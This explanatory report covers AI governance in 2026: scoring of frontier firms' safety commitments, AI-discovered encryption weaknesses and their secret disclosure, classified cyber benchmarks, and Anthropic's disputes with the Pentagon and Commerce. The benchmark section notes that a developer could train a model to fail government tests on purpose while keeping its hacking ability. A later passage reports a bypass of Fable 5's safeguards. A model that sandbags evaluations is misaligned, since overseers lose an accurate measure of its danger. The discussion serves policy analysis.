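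The average score across all eight promises was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored 0%.

The scores show that outsiders often had no way to confirm that companies had kept their public promises, not that companies broke nearly half of them. A company that had privately warned an intelligence agency could score zero for sharing with the government if it had published nothing about the warning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes lack permission to disclose what they have shared. The researchers also stopped collecting evidence before the Forum's members signed their agreement. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such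 commitments, explaining what they did about each one.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which describe how each company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from every competitor would have scored 54%.

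The study measured what companies had written down, so a careless company with a detailed document could outscore a careful one with a short document. Its more useful finding is that companies often said they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", so an outsider cannot tell whether they have kept their word. Such wording now has legal consequences in California, where SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

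## What does secrecy protect, and what does it cost?

Secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but also from customers, engineers and independent experts, who might have acted on them or noticed a mistake. The encryption disclosures of late 2026 showed both effects within a week.

### The encryption disclosures, in order

Most secure connections on the internet begin with a public-key method such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. These methods depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but a large enough quantum computer could. So in 2024 NIST published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics, and moving the world's computers to them will take years.

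In the months before December 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of today's encryption while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses privately to the US government.

Anthropic was also preparing to publish an unrelated result about post-quantum cryptography. On 16 November it sent the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers. Rumours started before the papers appeared. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming, though it would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted an unexplained link to the review group's website. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts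 told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. Hours earlier, two members of the House of Representatives had requested a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies on whether AI could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes the agency's announcement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Together with quantum computing, the NSA wrote, this was "a significant threat". The same day, in a joint statement, ONCD, NSA, and CISA said that recent AI advances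 "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. (ONCD is the Office of the National Cyber Director.)

That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly backed the government's guidance. The British government said there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption, according to Arab News.

A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but would not name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Outsiders tried to guess what had happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* still linked the warning to Anthropic's papers, and quoted a security executive who thought it was prompted by a rumour that AI had cracked a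 common form of RSA. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported that the investor Nic Carter had suggested to his followers that a laboratory might have found a faster way to break today's cryptography on ordinary computers, or that the NSA was worried about Anthropic's papers after all.

Investors were also guessing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and cyber-security shares soared. The announcements came so close together that it is hard to tell which moved the prices.

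On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were not an immediate threat to the public, and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers. They had consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when", and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food.

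| | Anthropic's published result | The undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What it concerns | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | Some of the encryption in use today |
| What is public | Four papers | That the weaknesses exist, and a few things they do not affect |
| Who has assessed it in public | The 21 cryptographers, and anyone else who wishes to | The two companies and the US government |
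| Danger today | None in practice | Not immediate, according to the companies and the agencies |

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's published result concerns lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices with a regular structure. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that would solve some of these problems much faster than earlier methods as *n*, one measure of their size, grows.

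The number of steps an attack takes can be written as 2 raised to an exponent. If the number of steps grows exponentially with *n*, doubling *n* doubles the exponent. In the new attack, the exponent grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of *n*. Going from *n* = 256 to *n* = 512 raises the base-2 logarithm from 8 to 9, so the exponent grows by about 27% (a factor of 81/64). Making *n* larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

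But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more components of that size. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Older attacks would need less computation, and even those are far beyond anyone's reach. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, but expected researchers to improve the attack soon.

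Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also released a version of its main claims in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check a proof. That helps check the logic but does not show how the attack would perform. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet.

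Outsiders could not do this kind of work on the undisclosed findings, so they studied the wording of the official statements instead. The NSA had warned of a "significant threat" but had also signed a joint statement denying an "immediate and widespread threat", which seemed contradictory. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements answered "different questions". The joint statement was about whether attackers could break well-built encryption now, while the NSA was worried about adversaries storing encrypted messages to read later.

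This is the most plausible reading, but the joint statement was also loosely worded. Taken literally, it ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. It did not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one the following year. The companies' statement three days later was more reassuring because it ruled out any immediate threat to the public.

The public statements allow some cautious guesses about the weaknesses, and a foreign code-breaking agency can make the same guesses from the same documents. Post-quantum cryptography mainly replaces public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, so the weaknesses are probably in those methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to remove several of them but did not say that anyone had broken them. The agency suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that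 could not yet change, so it presumably does not expect that version to fail soon.

### The case for withholding the details

A weakness in encryption is unusually well suited to secrecy because defenders can do most of their work without knowing what it is, while an attacker who knows only that it exists still has to find it. In its checklist, the NSA told operators to find out where they use encryption, demand quantum-resistant protection in new equipment, and plan to replace hardware they cannot update. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* added that operators should isolate and watch systems they could not fix at once. A bank would do much the same whether the flaw was in RSA or in elliptic curves.

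Defenders also need much more time than attackers. An attacker with a practical method could use it as soon as the software worked. Federal rules from June 2026 give agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 for most other systems.

Stored messages strengthen the case for secrecy. An ordinary software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the repair, but new encryption protects only the messages people send after installing it. If the companies published a working method for breaking the old encryption, anyone with an archive of intercepted messages could start reading them, including old messages from organisations that had upgraded years before. Waiting to publish until everyone had upgraded would not remove this danger, though some of the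 old secrets would matter less by then.

Experts can also underestimate a weakness. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's testers initially thought attackers could not exploit the flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent, and saw the danger only after further analysis. An encryption weakness that is impractical to exploit today might also prove exploitable if thousands of researchers, many using capable AI models, knew where to look. A company can't take back a paper once it is published, but it can withhold one and publish it later if the danger turns out to be small.

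These are strong reasons for delay, but they hold only if the weaknesses stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and others may well do the same. If both companies found the same ones, that would be stronger evidence that a third group could too, but their statement does not make clear whether they did. OpenAI and Anthropic warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

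Someone could also steal the findings. Newsbomb's *OpenAI και Anthropic εντόπισαν αδυναμίες στην κρυπτογράφηση του Διαδικτύου μέσω της ΑΙ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about level three of five on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can resist ordinary attacks but is vulnerable to sophisticated state espionage. Both companies say they have since tightened security. If those improvements were not enough, secrecy would keep the findings from university cryptographers more reliably than from a foreign intelligence service.

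### What a vague warning costs

People who have to act on a warning need to know how quickly to act, but the public statements give no date for when the old encryption might fail. A hospital that takes four years to upgrade will still be sending some records under that encryption in late 2030. If it has to keep those records private for 20 years, the encryption needs to last until 2050. If the hospital expected it to last that long, it could replace equipment on the normal schedule. If it expected the encryption to fail in 2028, it would move its most sensitive records first and perhaps stop sending some of them over the internet.

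A hospital might look at what better-informed organisations are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their upgrades from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, thought this signalled urgency even though the threat was not immediate, according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026). But AI companies are unusually attractive targets for spies, so their schedule may be a poor guide for a hospital.

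Outsiders also have to trust organizations with their own interests. AI companies benefit from seeming both powerful and responsible. The NSA spies on foreign communications and could gain from a delay, although nothing public suggests that it has used these weaknesses. The companies say they reported their findings promptly, but outsiders can't check this because the companies are withholding the dates.

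### The classified cyber benchmark

The June order on frontier AI creates a more lasting version of this problem because the government has not published the cyber threshold or the wider framework. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, noted that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many details remain confidential.

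The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the test tasks could help attackers. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, officials need to test it on a realistic network with realistic weaknesses. Published tasks would show attackers which methods the NSA considers most damaging, and might reveal flaws that nobody has repaired.

Developers could also train their models on published tasks. A model that had practised them would get a high score without necessarily being good at anything else. A developer that wanted to avoid government review might instead train its model to fail these tasks while keeping its general skill at hacking. If the developer also knew the passing score, it would know how badly the model had to do.

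The objection to keeping the threshold secret is that developers cannot plan for it. A company might not learn that its model is covered until the model is nearly finished, and that decision could delay the launch by weeks.

Outsiders worry instead that the test may be wrong. Suppose it has 50 separate tasks and covers any model that solves at least 30. A model that solves each task 60% of the time will average 30, but its score on a single run will typically be three or four tasks higher or lower by chance (the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.5). Officials could therefore classify the same model differently from one run to the next. They may have dealt with this by running the test many times, but outsiders cannot tell. Outsiders also cannot check whether models that reach the threshold are more dangerous than models that don't.

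The agencies could keep the tasks secret and still publish how they test, much as examination boards publish the syllabus and the marking rules but not next year's questions. They could say what kinds of ability they measure, what tools the model may use, how many times they run each task and how often the result changes, without helping an attacker much.

Whether to keep the threshold itself secret is harder to judge. Nuclear power companies knew the details of the secret threat their guards had to defeat, because they could not have prepared for it otherwise. Large AI developers may work out roughly where the cyber threshold is even if they are not told, by submitting several versions of a model and comparing the answers with their own test results. A small company with one model cannot do this, so keeping the threshold secret may mostly disadvantage newcomers.

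### Cleared and uncleared staff

A company that learns a secret often has to act on it through people who do not know it. Suppose a security manager with a clearance hears at a classified briefing that a foreign service can exploit a certain encryption program. She tells her engineers to replace it by March. They ask why this should come before the other twenty jobs on their list, and she can't say. They then suggest keeping the old program for traffic inside the company, which would save a month. She knows this is dangerous because the foreign service is already inside networks like theirs, but she can't explain that without giving away the secret.

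She can still refuse, and the engineers will probably do as she asks. But they cannot test whether the new program removes the danger, because they don't know what the danger is. They may also repeat the mistake in the next product. Refusing without an explanation also gives them a clue about what she is keeping secret.

The division is slightly different for the encryption findings, because OpenAI and Anthropic themselves made the discoveries and chose to restrict access. The mathematicians who understand a weakness may therefore lack the clearance to know which foreign service is looking for it, and colleagues who do know may not be able to follow the mathematics.

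Companies could reduce the problem by seeking clearances for a few engineers in each important team as well as for executives, though some good engineers will not want one. A cryptographer who learns a secret result in a briefing and later has a similar idea of her own may struggle to show that the idea was hers, and may have to ask the government before publishing. The Public Cryptography Study Group avoided such restrictions by working without clearances, but its members had to accept on trust that secrecy was needed.

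### How to release more

The simplest remedy is a better unclassified summary. The NSA's advice in December covered what to do but gave organisations little help in deciding how urgently to do it. The agencies could also say what sort of attacker could exploit the weakness, whether messages already stored are at risk, which systems should change first and how confident they are. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's assessment of the lattice papers is a good model. In a few paragraphs, the group explained what the attack affects, what it doesn't affect and what discovery would make it more serious. Each extra detail would help attackers a little, so officials would probably still leave out the name of the affected method.

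The review group also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. This would help defenders choose what to rely on. It would also save attackers some time, since they could skip the approaches that had failed, but it would help them much less than a working method would.

Another remedy is to set a date for releasing the details. CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in July 2025, and OpenAI described them publicly that September. The encryption findings need a longer delay because of the stored messages, and perhaps some details should stay secret for decades. A date would still be useful if someone had to decide by then whether to release more. In mid-2027, for example, when the two companies expect to have upgraded their own systems, they and the government could either publish more or explain who had decided to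 wait and until when.

The companies could also use cryptography to show that they knew something by a certain date without revealing what it was. Each could record its findings and their dates in a sealed document and publish a digital fingerprint of it now. If the company later released the document, the fingerprint would show whether the text had changed. It would not prove when the company first made the discovery.

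A small panel of independent cryptographers with clearances could review the findings that have to stay secret and publish only a verdict, such as whether they agree that there is no immediate threat. The companies and the NSA should not employ or choose the panel's members. Reviewers who can't show their reasoning will not convince everyone, but a hospital would learn more from even a published disagreement among them than from a statement by organisations that all had a part in the decision.

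None of this works without someone to run it, and no agency was willing to do that for the redacted H5N1 papers.

### Could an AI finding be secret from its creation?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have kept their findings secret voluntarily. The US government would have had difficulty forcing them to under existing law.

The closest thing to such a power is the Atomic Energy Act's rule on Restricted Data, which makes no exception for information produced by a computer. If a model worked out a new bomb design, the Energy Department could argue that the answer was secret as soon as it appeared on the screen, even if a student was reading it. The model's weights would be a harder case, because they contain no readable design but might produce one on request. The government would also face the free-speech question that the courts left undecided in the *Progressive* case. The act doesn't cover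 a general method of breaking encryption or growing a pathogen.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can issue secrecy orders on inventions in any subject, such as the one George Davida received in 1978, but only when somebody has applied for a patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The act does not apply to a company that never seeks a patent, and AI developers had little reason to seek one, since American law does not allow patents on mathematical ideas as such.

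Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and they apply to foreign employees inside the United States. If the Commerce Department sent a company a letter about an encryption finding, as it did about Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the company might have to keep the finding from many of its researchers, though American colleagues could still discuss it freely. The rules generally exempt information that is already public, so a company that wanted to escape them would have an incentive to publish.

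The government could try to require a licence for publication itself, but would probably face a court challenge. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could issue a new decision.

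Contracts are more reliable, as the Atomic Energy Commission found with KMS, but they bind only those who sign them. A developer can agree to keep a finding secret in return for government expertise, and staff who accept clearances must protect what they hear in classified briefings.

Congress could create a new category of secret for dangerous AI findings, but it would have to define those findings before anyone had made them. A category such as "methods of breaking encryption" would cover much of an ordinary university course. A narrower law might cover only practical attacks on widely used encryption, but someone would have to decide which attacks were practical. The review group had the complete papers and about two weeks for its initial assessment of Anthropic's lattice result. As more people gain access to models that can make such discoveries, the first person to hold a new secret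 may be a customer who asked a mathematics question and doesn't know that sharing the answer is illegal.

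## Who takes part, and can a developer refuse?

Existing law gives the US government little control over most AI findings, so it relies on companies to consult with it voluntarily. Officials also have a say in who else gets access to a powerful model before its public release. Companies that disagree with officials can face consequences, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### How officials choose trusted partners

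The June order lets developers and the government choose trusted partners together but gives no criteria for the choice, as A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but a particular hospital can't tell from this whether it qualifies.

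Early access is worth money. If two banks use the same payment software and one gets a model that can find the software's flaws a month before the other does, it can start repairs while the other doesn't yet know what to repair. A security company on the list could spend that month building products around the model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out of the framework may also find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves. A&O Shearman advises interested companies to approach the agencies early, which is easiest for those that already have lawyers in Washington.

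Until June 2026, developers themselves chose who got access to their models. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations in April and announced an expansion to about 200 on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. Later that month the Commerce Department drew up a list of about 100 approved American recipients for Mythos 5, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). OpenAI meanwhile limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he didn't object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

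The best-qualified partners may also be the developer's rivals. Amazon invests in Anthropic and competes with it, as the think tank CEPA notes. In June, Amazon warned the government about a flaw in Anthropic's safeguards. A partner that finds a flaw ought to report it, and nothing public suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how officials weigh such conflicts of interest.

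Other groups are mostly absent. Smaller developers did not comment on the draft framework, which reportedly excludes open models. That exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, which gives officials more reason to see it beforehand.

Academics tend to take part when a company invites them, as Anthropic did with the cryptographers who reviewed its lattice papers. Civil-society groups were more involved in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon than in the talks. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians.

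### The case for a small circle

Every organisation that receives a restricted model adds to the risk that a spy or a careless employee will leak it. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%. The real figures are unknown and would vary widely between a large cloud company and a local water utility, but the risk grows quickly with the number of partners.

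Limiting access to a small group may not keep others out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos despite its limited release.

A small group can also move faster, since officials can brief ten companies in an afternoon, and officials can speak more openly if they know everyone in the room. The case for a small group is strongest for details that would help an attacker, such as an unrepaired flaw. It is weaker for general questions like how officials choose partners or how long a review takes, which academics and smaller companies could discuss without learning anything dangerous.

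The security argument also has a limit, because a partner that never receives the model can't use it to repair its systems. Attackers may get similar abilities from another model a few months later, and they will look for the hospitals and utilities that were not given access.

### Clearances, secure rooms and foreign staff

To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance as well as clearances for its staff. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A developer that waited to apply until it had a model to submit for the 30-day review would probably have replaced that model before it received a decision on its clearance.

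Levi and colleagues advise developers to arrange clearances before the classified tests begin. This is easier for a large company, which can have people vetted without knowing exactly when it will need them. Small developers could borrow a secure room from an agency or a larger contractor instead of building one. Officials could also keep as much of the work as possible unclassified, as NNSA did with the indicators it wrote for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

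Citizenship is a harder barrier to overcome. The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. A naturalised American born in India can apply, but a colleague who is still an Indian citizen usually can't, even if she designed the part of the model that officials want to discuss. Agencies can grant foreigners with rare skills limited access for particular work, at lower levels of secrecy. Otherwise the company has to send someone who is eligible but may not know the answer.

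The export controls on Anthropic's models in June made the problem much worse for two weeks, because they covered the company's own foreign employees. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June let those employees and foreign employees of the approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department had apparently accepted that Anthropic could not do without its foreign employees.

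### When rivals share information

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Two developers can probably warn each other about a jailbreak without much risk, but if they also agreed to delay their next models until both had fixed it, customers could accuse them of conspiring to hold back products. Joint calls about safeguards also carry some antitrust risk because an engineer might mention a launch date or a price.

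The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information protects some of these exchanges, but not an agreement about when to release a model. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. They could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. An official would then be present, and companies that wanted to compare their mistakes in private might say less.

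Narrow technical projects are safer. For example, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on a common scale for ranking the severity of jailbreaks, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The scale wouldn't determine when a company sells a product, and it might have prevented some of the argument in June.

### Which allies received Mythos

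Until 12 June, Anthropic decided which foreign organisations could use its restricted models. Project Glasswing, its programme for distributing Mythos, had international as well as American partners. The UK AISI also helped test the safeguards of Fable 5, the version of Mythos meant for the public, before its launch.

Commerce took over the decision with an order that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, with no exception for allied officials. Bracy observed in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the order arrived just as G7 leaders were gathering. The partial release on 26 June covered only American organisations. When the department lifted the remaining controls four days later, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. Foreign partners therefore waited longer than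 approved American ones, although it is less clear which governments asked for Mythos and were turned down.

The delay also undercut a programme Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete AI systems, including chips, software and models. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) described the conflict between that programme and the June restrictions. A foreign health ministry considering an American system now had to plan for the possibility that Washington would switch the model off at short notice.

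### The quarrel over military use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began with procurement. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

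That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Officials objected to a private company having a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled that Anthropic had suggested officers could call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules. The company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those rules.

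On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were in tension, since the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security.

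Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The order to stop using Anthropic's products also affected agencies that had no part in the dispute. NNSA, whose specialists had helped build the nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's technology and sent the company stop-work orders. The court record shows that a dispute with one department can disrupt a company's relations with another within days, but it does not show whether this interrupted the classifier project.

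### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic at an early stage on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation during an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

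Lin gave her final decision on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns "an adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic was not such an adversary, that officials had denied it a hearing, and that they had punished it for criticising the government, in violation of the First Amendment. In the four-page memorandum that gave the government's reasoning, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk, along with a question one of its executives had asked about the use of Claude in an operation. By the time of Lin's decision, the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic could reach into Claude and disable it.

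The appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read this as requiring no hostile motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought only the company's conduct mattered under the law.

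Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes, and the appeals judges said they did not disagree with Lin's conclusion about motive. But the courts disagree about retaliation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court attributed the ban to failed contract talks, partly because the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. Lin relied on what officials said and did when they announced the ban.

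Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, warned that the majority's reading would let the government treat any contractor as a supply-chain risk for enforcing an unwelcome restriction, even a lawful one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud provider would count as a risk if it threatened to cut off a customer who had not paid.

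The opposite view has some merit. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. The designation goes further by preventing other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

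On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The designation upheld in Washington remains in force for Defense Department work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Fox Business reported that officials had told the company this release would be the first test of the new executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others.

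Amazon then reported that its researchers had found a way around them. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides describe the flaw and the telephone calls that day very differently.

| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
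|---|---|---|
| The flaw | It gave Fable users the full cyber abilities of Mythos | It exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them too |
| The response | Amodei called it a minor risk and refused to fix it, according to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump | The company never refused to fix anything, according to a source close to it |
| The request | Officials asked for repairs, and Anthropic did not take them seriously enough | Officials gave no details and wanted Fable offline within 90 minutes, according to the same source |
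| The controls | A last resort | A misunderstanding, and a standard that would stop all new models if officials applied it to everyone |

*Echoes of Export Control Past* (Forecast International, 2026), citing Politico, reports that officials told Amodei the NSA had verified the flaw. The NSA and Anthropic could both have been right about what they tested, because verifying that a trick works is different from agreeing on how much harm it could do. Suspected Chinese access, reported by Semafor, is another possible motive, but Anthropic said officials had not raised it when discussing the controls. Sacks denied that the quarrel with the Pentagon had anything to do with the decision.

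The legal basis was also uncertain. Export rules were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Reddie notes that an AI model can stay on an American server while people abroad use it over the internet, and that officials have not settled when this counts as an export.

### Did officials restrict the models to gain access to them?

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic also gave designated government partners more early access to its models.

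The evidence does not show that Washington restricted the models in order to get access to them, although the order of events could suggest it. Officials said they acted because of the flaw and Anthropic's response to it, and one report added suspected Chinese access. None of the reasons they gave was that Anthropic had denied them access. The government had been able to test Fable before its launch, and press reports in April said the NSA was starting to use an earlier version of Mythos.

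Wider access was therefore part of the settlement, but the evidence so far suggests it was not the reason for the dispute. That difference may not matter much to the next developer. CEPA argues that the controls turned voluntary review into required oversight, and a company that saw what Anthropic agreed to with its best models offline could reasonably conclude the same.

### What "voluntary" means in practice

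OpenAI seems to have noticed the order to Anthropic. Two weeks later, on 26 June, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. It objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Fortune (2026) described OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration, though no official had used a legal power against it.

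A developer can still refuse to submit a model under the June order without breaking any law. But the government may be its customer, may control its exports, and has a say in who becomes a trusted partner, so refusing one official can bring a penalty from another. Anthropic's experience shows that officials are willing to use strong measures quickly, and that a court may take months to decide whether they were entitled to. Its disputes were about military terms and a reported flaw, however, so they don't prove that officials would punish a company merely for declining a test.

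Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported in late June that both companies were pressing for a set review process instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent procedure. Such a law would make the system formally less voluntary, but it might give developers more freedom in practice because they would know what officials could ask for and how to contest a decision.

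### Does pressure make companies more honest?

Officials can argue that pressure made the companies cooperate in earnest. Anthropic gave the government more access after the controls than before, and developers began work on a common scale for jailbreaks. Fox Business reported a feeling in the White House, Commerce and the Treasury that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. The nuclear industry offers some support for this view, since plant operators shared their faults with INPO knowing that the NRC could act against them.

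The opposing argument is that companies will learn to hide bad news. A developer that reports a jailbreak before a launch may lose weeks of sales, so its managers might tell staff to put less in writing or test less thoroughly. Michael, whose memorandum treated an executive's question as part of the risk, is now designing the system through which companies are supposed to warn the government early.

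Since June, OpenAI and Anthropic have both told governments about accidents with their agents and reported their encryption findings privately. This is evidence that they have not stopped talking, but it does not settle the matter. The accidents involved outside organisations that might have discovered them anyway, and the encryption weaknesses were not faults in the companies' own products. A better test would be whether a company reports a near miss that nobody else could see, but outsiders cannot count the ones that go unreported.

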